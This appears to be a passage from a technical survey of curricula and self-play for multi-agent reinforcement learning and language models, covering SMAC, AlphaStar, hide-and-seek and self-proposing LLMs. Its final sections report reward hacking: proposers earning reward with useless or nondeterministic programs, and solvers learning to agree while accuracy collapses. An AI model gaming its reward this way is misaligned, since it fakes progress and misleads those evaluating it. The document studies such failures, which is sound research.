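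The momentum rule has a similar problem. If the team improves at a steady rate, the acceleration is zero and the momentum settles at tanh(β), which is at most 0.075. Promotion requires 0.2, so a steadily improving team would never move up. Reaching 0.2 would take sudden jumps in reward, and even one very large jump is not enough if the momentum starts at zero, because tanh is always below 1. The acceleration is also noisy. If the average reward varies between evaluations with a standard deviation of 0.5, on SMAC's scale of about 0 to 20, the acceleration has a standard deviation of about 1.2. It would then be below the warning threshold of −0.05 nearly half the time, even if the team's ability stayed the same.

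The stability test is also strict for samples of 32 games. A team with a constant true win rate of 0.65 would fail it about half the time by chance, while one with a win rate of 0.85 would nearly always pass.

In the revision, the printed formula for the lower threshold includes an anchor, and the given value of 5 puts the threshold above 1. Every win rate would then count as low enough for a move down, so only the momentum would limit such moves.

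The released code may differ from the printed formulas. For example, if it measured win rates as percentages, a slope of 0.1 would be easy to reach. The results would still be valid for that code, but nobody could reproduce the code from the paper alone.

### Crediting each soldier

A policy that worked before may fail when the opponent changes, and a shared reward doesn't show which soldier should act differently. Jin and colleagues therefore add a credit-assignment method called Counterfactual Group Relative Policy Advantage (CGRPA).

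It builds on QMIX, in which each soldier has a network that estimates the value of each action it can take. During training, another network combines these estimates into a value for the whole team, Q_tot. The team value never falls when one soldier's estimate rises, so in battle each soldier can choose the action with its highest estimate.

CGRPA estimates how much a soldier's action mattered by comparing it with what the soldier might have done instead:

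A_i = Q_tot(actual actions) − E[Q_tot(same actions, but soldier i chooses again)] − αD_KL(π_i ‖ π_avg).

The second term keeps everyone else's actions fixed and averages over the actions that soldier i's policy might have chosen. Suppose the team value is 12 if the soldier attacks, 8 if it retreats and 6 if it stands still, and its policy chooses these actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 9.6, so attacking gets a credit of 2.4 and standing still gets −3.6. CGRPA multiplies the credit by 0.5 and adds it to the soldier's own estimate.

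CGRPA takes its comparison with alternative actions from an earlier method, COMA. Its name also refers to GRPO, which compares complete attempts, whereas CGRPA compares possible actions in one situation.

The last term, weighted by α, penalizes a soldier for behaving differently from the average soldier. This could steady training when all the soldiers have the same job, but it could do harm when they have different jobs. On MMM2, for instance, the team has seven marines and two marauders, which shoot, and one medivac, which heals the others and so shouldn't act like the average of its teammates.

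### Results against ordinary QMIX

Jin and colleagues trained CL-MARL on 17 maps and compared it with QMIX and other algorithms, using five runs for each. These are approximate final win rates against level 7 on four of the harder maps.

| Map | QMIX | CL-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| 7s7z | 45% | 65% |
| 5s10z | 10% | 50% |
| 1c3s8z_vs_1c3s9z | 15% | 50% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 10% | 40% |

On 27m_vs_30m, CL-MARL also reached about 40%, the highest of the algorithms tested, while two of the others won almost no battles. On MMM2, it did about as well as QMIX and worse than QPLEX, another relative of QMIX. Jin and colleagues suggest that CL-MARL lacks a way to refine the behaviour of each type of soldier. The penalty for differing from the average could be part of the reason.

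On some maps, including 7s7z and 5m_vs_6m, CL-MARL could take more than 500,000 steps to begin improving, while the other algorithms typically took about 200,000. The curriculum did not make early learning easier on these maps, although one would normally expect starting with a weaker opponent to do so.

Some of the gains are large, but the baselines look weak. Ellis and colleagues' blind soldiers won often on 27m_vs_30m with both QMIX and MAPPO, so 40% is a low win rate for that map. The comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different versions of the game and different amounts of training, but it suggests that better training settings could have helped at least as much as a curriculum.

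With only five runs per algorithm, smaller differences are uncertain. Jin and colleagues show 85% confidence intervals, and the usual 95% intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide. They also judge some variants by the average of each run's 20 best evaluations, which favours unstable methods because a team whose win rate swings widely will have more unusually good evaluations.

### Whether the curriculum caused the gain

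CL-MARL differs from QMIX in both its opponents and its credit assignment. To separate their effects, Jin and colleagues removed the credit method and kept FlexDiff. This lowered the final win rate on 8m_vs_9m from 80% to 68%. On 2c_vs_64zg, the team without the credit method learned quickly at first but got worse after about 600,000 steps.

Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the credit method steadies the team when the level changes. That may be true, but the method could equally help a team that always faces level 7. They did not train a team with the credit method against a fixed opponent, so most of CL-MARL's advantage over QMIX could come from better credit assignment rather than the curriculum.

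The decline on 2c_vs_64zg is even harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues attribute it to changes in difficulty, which they say left the team with a poor policy. If they are right, the curriculum itself led the team to the kind of poor policy it was meant to avoid. But Michalski and colleagues found that the difficulty level had no effect on this map. If that also holds here, the decline must have another cause, such as ordinary instability in training.

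The printed rule raises a similar doubt about the hardest maps. A team that wins 40% of its games against level 7 never meets the threshold for promotion, even from level 1. If the code follows the 2025 formulas, a typical team on 27m_vs_30m or 3s5z_vs_3s6z never faced a stronger opponent than the one it started with, so its improvement can't have come from a gradual increase in difficulty.

There is also no control in which the opponent's level varies at random, so any benefit could come from facing opponents of varied strength rather than from the schedule.

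Jin and colleagues have only weak evidence that QMIX and similar algorithms often get stuck in local optima on maps such as 3s5z. A team with a low win rate after a fixed number of steps may simply be learning slowly. Even blind soldiers can win on 3s5z and similar maps, so a good policy can't be very hard to find.

The time limit is another explanation for low win rates. SMAC counts a battle as lost if any enemy is alive when time runs out. When Jin and colleagues extended the limit on MMM2 and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, CL-MARL won significantly more often, and in recorded battles its soldiers finished off the enemy after the original deadline. They say CL-MARL then also beat QMIX, but the comparison is fair only if QMIX had the extra time as well.

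The experiments provide even less evidence about generalisation. Jin and colleagues argue that training against one fixed opponent produces teams that can't adapt to others, but they test every team at level 7, the level at which the QMIX teams trained. A fair test would use opponents that none of the teams had trained against.

The added computation is probably small. Jin and colleagues estimate that the full method takes 8% to 15% more time than QMIX, almost all of it for credit assignment. They didn't measure the added time, and they leave a comparison at equal computation to future work.

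### Other ways to choose scripted opponents

Pantè and colleagues vary the map as well as the opponent's level. After each stage of training, a model that can process video receives a recording of one battle, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, then recommends the next map and level. In one case, a team had lost every game, but the video showed that it had come close to winning, with several soldiers left against a single enemy. The model kept the team on the same map, and the team's win rate rose to about 80%.

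Each curriculum had 16 stages of 10 million steps. The teams then trained against level 5 for another 10 million steps on a map they had never seen. The table shows their final win rates there, averaged over five runs.

| Earlier training | 10m_vs_11m | 3s_vs_4z | 3s5z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Random maps and levels | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Chosen from text only | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
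| Chosen from text and video | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Level replay by positive value loss | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Random tasks are the fairest comparison because they took the same amount of training. The video-based curriculum was clearly better than random tasks only on 3s_vs_4z. On 3s5z its lead was within the margins of error, and on 10m_vs_11m the two hardly differed. The video-based curricula often included 3s_vs_3z and 3s_vs_5z, which are very similar to 3s_vs_4z, so doing well on that new map may not have required much generalisation.

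Good settings for the learning algorithm mattered as much as the curriculum. Pantè and colleagues also trained teams directly, using the best known settings for each map. These teams did better than those trained with the video-based curriculum on two of the three maps and about as well on 3s5z. Finding the settings had taken about 17 billion steps per map, compared with 160 million for the whole curriculum. But the settings for these maps are already published, so someone who wants to win on one of them can train directly.

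The choice of scripted opponent can strongly affect how well skills carry over. In *TextCraft* (2026), a language model called Luna learned a strategy game by playing against one of four scripted bots or a mixture of all four. Against the bot that concentrated on its economy, Luna lost the first four training games and won the next twenty, but it then won only 23 of 80 games against a panel of eight opponents. After training with the mixture it won 50, more than after training with most of the single bots, and after training against the defensive bot alone it won 63.

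Tao and colleagues tested the defenders from their fixed-timetable curriculum against attackers of many agilities. Newer versions of the StarCraft benchmark allow similar tests of team combat. *MARPO* (2025) describes SMAC-HARD, which switches randomly between several scripted opponents because teams often overfit to the single opponent in SMAC. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the battle the same and changes several aspects of the enemy's behaviour. SMACv2, by contrast, changes the armies and their starting positions, so a good result there doesn't show that a team can handle an unfamiliar enemy strategy. *SLICR* (2026) extends SMAC-HARD with enemy teams that use learned policies. It freezes those policies and trains teams against some of the opponents, reserving the others for testing.

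## Learning opponents: self-play as a curriculum

A curriculum of scripted opponents requires ranking them by strength, and StarCraft II's built-in difficulty levels show that such rankings can be unreliable. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent gets stronger whenever it does. This keeps games close without a ranking, and it has helped produce superhuman programs for chess and Go. But self-play agents can also cycle through the same strategies without getting stronger overall, and language models that set their own problems often stop improving or get much worse.

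### Even matches, but no fixed measure of progress

If a game is symmetric and has no draws, an agent wins half its games against an identical copy, which is the success rate with the highest learnability. This also helps with sparse reward. A beginner almost never beats an expert, but when two beginners play each other, one of them has to win. (If the game allows draws, two beginners may draw every time and learn nothing.)

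The drawback is that the win rate no longer measures skill, because two equally matched experts split their games as evenly as two beginners. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on simple games. At steps 16, 128 and 384, the model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. If such small leads combine as chess ratings do, a model that consistently won 51.7% of these games would win 84% against its version from 384 steps earlier. But telling 51.7% from 50% takes about 3,300 games, so a model that had stopped improving could easily produce similar figures. Measuring progress requires opponents or tests that stay the same.

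### Rock, paper, scissors

In self-play, agents can keep beating their predecessors without making overall progress. Suppose the first agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each new agent learns the best response to the previous one. The second agent plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock, so the fourth is identical to the first even though each new agent beat its predecessor in every game.

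Fictitious self-play avoids this by training each new agent against all earlier ones, chosen with equal probability. The second agent again plays paper. The third faces one rock and one paper, so its best answer is also paper. If an agent switches moves whenever two are equally good, the pool develops like this, with a win counting 1 and a loss −1:

| Agents in the pool | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best possible average score against the pool |
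|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0.01 |

The pool approaches an equal mixture of the three moves, which no opponent can beat on average. But the newest agents still cycle through the moves, now in runs of three papers, three scissors and three rocks. The guarantee applies to the whole pool, so someone who keeps only the latest agent may end up with one that always plays paper.

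### AlphaStar's choice of opponents

DeepMind (2019) found that fictitious self-play wasn't enough to produce strong agents for the full game of StarCraft II. Its program AlphaStar therefore gives some past opponents more weight than others. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the rule. If the agent beats opponent B with probability x_B, it plays B with probability

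f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. One version, f(x) = (1 − x)^k, favours hard opponents, and a larger k makes the preference stronger. The other, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours even matches and is the same formula as learnability. Here is how the rules would divide training between three opponents, using k = 2:

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal choice | Hard opponents | Even matches |
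|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |

Preferring the hardest opponents seems risky because choosing the tasks with the lowest success rate failed badly in Tzannetos and colleagues' experiments. AlphaStar limits the risk by mixing its opponents. The main agents normally play 35% of their games against current agents, 50% against past players chosen by the weighting rule, and 15% against both old versions they can no longer beat and past specialists. Agents that struggle switch to opponents of about their own strength.

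The specialists, called exploiters, train to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole pool, and their frozen copies join the pool. An exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games against a current main agent practises against earlier versions of that agent, chosen by the even-match rule. This creates a curriculum from easier to harder opponents. It requires up-to-date win rates, so AlphaStar plays extra games just to estimate them.

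Vinyals and colleagues used one map and only main agents to compare the ways of choosing opponents. They measured playing strength by Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, by weighted choice | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
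| Half current, half weighted choice | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced a strong agent, but it lost more often than it won against some of its earlier versions. Adding past opponents to training largely fixed this. The change raised the agent's rating by only 21 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of games against the pure self-play agent, so past opponents mainly protected against forgetting.

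Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. This comparison probably favours the exploiters somewhat, because they need their own training and the test agents included exploiters from an earlier league.

Evenly matched games did not solve the exploration problem. Two beginners can play each other for a very long time without discovering how to build and use an air force. Without data from human games, AlphaStar reached an Elo of only 149, while the built-in "very easy" opponent had 418. The full system first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, which put it above 84% of ranked human players. After 44 days of league training, it was above 99.8%.

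The league produced almost 900 frozen players. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles among these players, in which each player beats the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 of these cycles consisted entirely of main agents, so the main agents seem to have made real progress instead of repeating old strategies.

### Hide-and-seek

Self-play can also lead agents to skills that nobody rewarded directly. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers at OpenAI. The hiders got a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Before the seekers could move, the hiders had time to rearrange boxes and ramps and lock them in place. New strategies appeared in this order:

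| Approximate episodes (millions) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| 100 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 | Hiders first lock the ramps far from the shelter |
| 380 | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Each strategy gave the other team a new problem, so the training formed a curriculum that nobody had designed. The box riding depended on a quirk of the simulator that let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the surroundings less, so an improving opponent alone was not enough to produce them all.

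Reward was a poor measure of progress here too. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often didn't have time to lock them all.

Baker and colleagues then retrained the agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had trained on rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek agents did best on three tasks:

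- locking a box and returning to the start;
- locking four boxes in an order they had to discover;
- placing boxes on marked sites.

They did slightly worse than the exploration-trained agents at counting hidden objects. When they had to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, which is surprising given how much practice the hiders had at building shelters.

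The differences were small, and most results came from three runs. The comparison also doesn't count the hundreds of millions of episodes of hide-and-seek, so it measures weak transfer. If the only goal is an agent that can place boxes, training it directly would almost certainly take less computation. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily.

### When one agent sets tasks for another

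In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2017, one agent (Alice) performs a task and another (Bob) has to repeat or undo it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_A = c · max(0, t_B − t_A) and R_B = −c · t_B,

where c is a constant. If Alice reaches a switch in 5 steps and Bob needs 12, Alice earns 7c. A long walk that takes Alice 40 steps and Bob 42 earns only 2c. Alice therefore gains most from tasks that are quick for Alice but slow for Bob, and has to find new ones as Bob improves. When Bob has to repeat the task from the same starting position, Alice has already shown that it is possible. The curriculum can't go beyond what Alice can do, however.

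A curriculum can also choose both the opponent and the environment. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example to show why a curriculum should choose them together. The numbers in the example are the learner's regret.

| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
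| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.350 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

Level 3 and opponent C have the highest averages, but combining them gives a regret of only 0.4. The highest regret, 0.6, comes from opponent A on level 1.

MAESTRO keeps frozen copies of the learner as opponents and stores a separate set of high-regret levels for each. It usually picks the opponent whose set contains the level with the highest estimated regret, but every opponent has some chance of being picked. Freezing the copies matters because a regret estimate soon goes out of date if the opponent keeps learning.

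Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on a laser-tag game and a two-car racing game. They compared it with six baselines, each pairing either random levels or level replay with either pure self-play or one of the two kinds of opponent pool. MAESTRO had the best average results in both games, on unfamiliar levels and against unfamiliar opponents. In laser tag, it also did better than two variants, one that picked the opponent at random and one that picked by win rate. Its agents also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level for the same number of updates.

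The comparison with level replay is reasonably fair because both methods use some episodes only for scoring. The specialists learned from every episode, so MAESTRO probably simulated about twice as many steps as they did for the same number of updates.

An unrelated method, also called *MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025), uses a language model to write traffic scenarios for training a team of 16 traffic-light controllers. Every version tested used a curriculum written by a language model, so the results don't show whether such a curriculum helps.

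### Language models that play games

In *SPIRAL*, a language model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning that they had not used in training. The table shows average scores, including those of models trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

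| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains outside the games are large for the three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, but only 2.0 and 1.4 points for the other two. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write out an answer properly, which almost any training by reward could teach. Training the smallest model on the poker game alone raised its average to 43.4, though the game uses only three cards.

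Liu and colleagues attribute the gains from self-play to the improving opponent. Models that trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, gained less, although their win rate against it rose from 0% to 62.5%. An opponent of matched difficulty would have helped at the start, when the model never won. At a 62.5% win rate, however, the fixed opponent was still not too easy, since learnability was 0.234 out of a possible 0.25. The later difference is more likely due to the model overfitting to one opponent's weaknesses.

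Playing both sides also caused a problem when one role had an advantage. Suppose whoever moves first wins 70% of the time, with rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average reward is then 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second, so training would tend to reinforce whatever the model did when it moved first. Liu and colleagues subtract a running average of the reward, kept separately for each game and role, so in this example a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

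### Language models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced the game with programming problems that the model writes for itself. As proposer, the model writes a small program with an input, and Python runs it to find the correct output. As solver, the same model has to predict the output, find a suitable input or reconstruct the program. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's measured success rate r:

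- 0 if r is 0 or 1;
- 1 − r otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderate difficulty, but one success in eight attempts earns 0.875 and four earn only 0.5. Chance makes very hard problems less attractive, because the solver may fail every attempt. If the true success rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n.

With eight attempts at each problem, the proposer's expected reward is highest when the success rate p is 0.26. With 64 attempts, the best success rate for the proposer drops to 0.06, so measuring difficulty more accurately would push the curriculum towards much harder problems.

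Practising on code also raised average mathematics scores, by 10.9 points for a general base model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 for a version specialised in code. On coding and mathematics together, the best model scored 1.8 points more than earlier models trained on human-written problems.

### Stalls and collapse

Later work has found these gains hard to sustain. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes systems that level off or collapse after a few rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) studied R-Zero, a similar method with no outside check on the answers, and found that the curriculum stagnated early, around when the solver stopped improving. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) discusses one explanation, that the proposer finds ways to earn its reward without writing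 useful problems.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested two possible safeguards. One was a filter that admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The other rewarded the solver for matching the true output rather than for agreeing with its own other answers. They tested both in Python and in a very simple language whose programs always have one clear output, and measured the share of predictions that were correct.

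| Proposer judges answers by | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
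| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The models learned with the filter on, even when the solver's reward didn't depend on the true output. Every Python run without the filter collapsed. Rewarding the true output didn't prevent this, because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output changed each time they were run. In the simple language, which rules out such programs, models rewarded for the true output stayed close to their starting accuracy.

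The proposer's reward may have made the collapse more likely. Pu and colleagues set it to 1 minus the solver's success rate, even when that rate was zero, so an unsolvable problem earned the highest reward. The same flaw leads an adversary to wall off the goal of a maze. *Absolute Zero* gives unsolvable problems no reward and also filters them out.

Rewarding agreement caused a different failure. If all 16 of the solver's answers match, each earns the full reward, even if they are all wrong. In Python, solvers trained with this reward and no filter learned to agree almost perfectly within about 200 steps, while their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Even when the filter let through only 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, before accuracy on the separate test questions had dropped.
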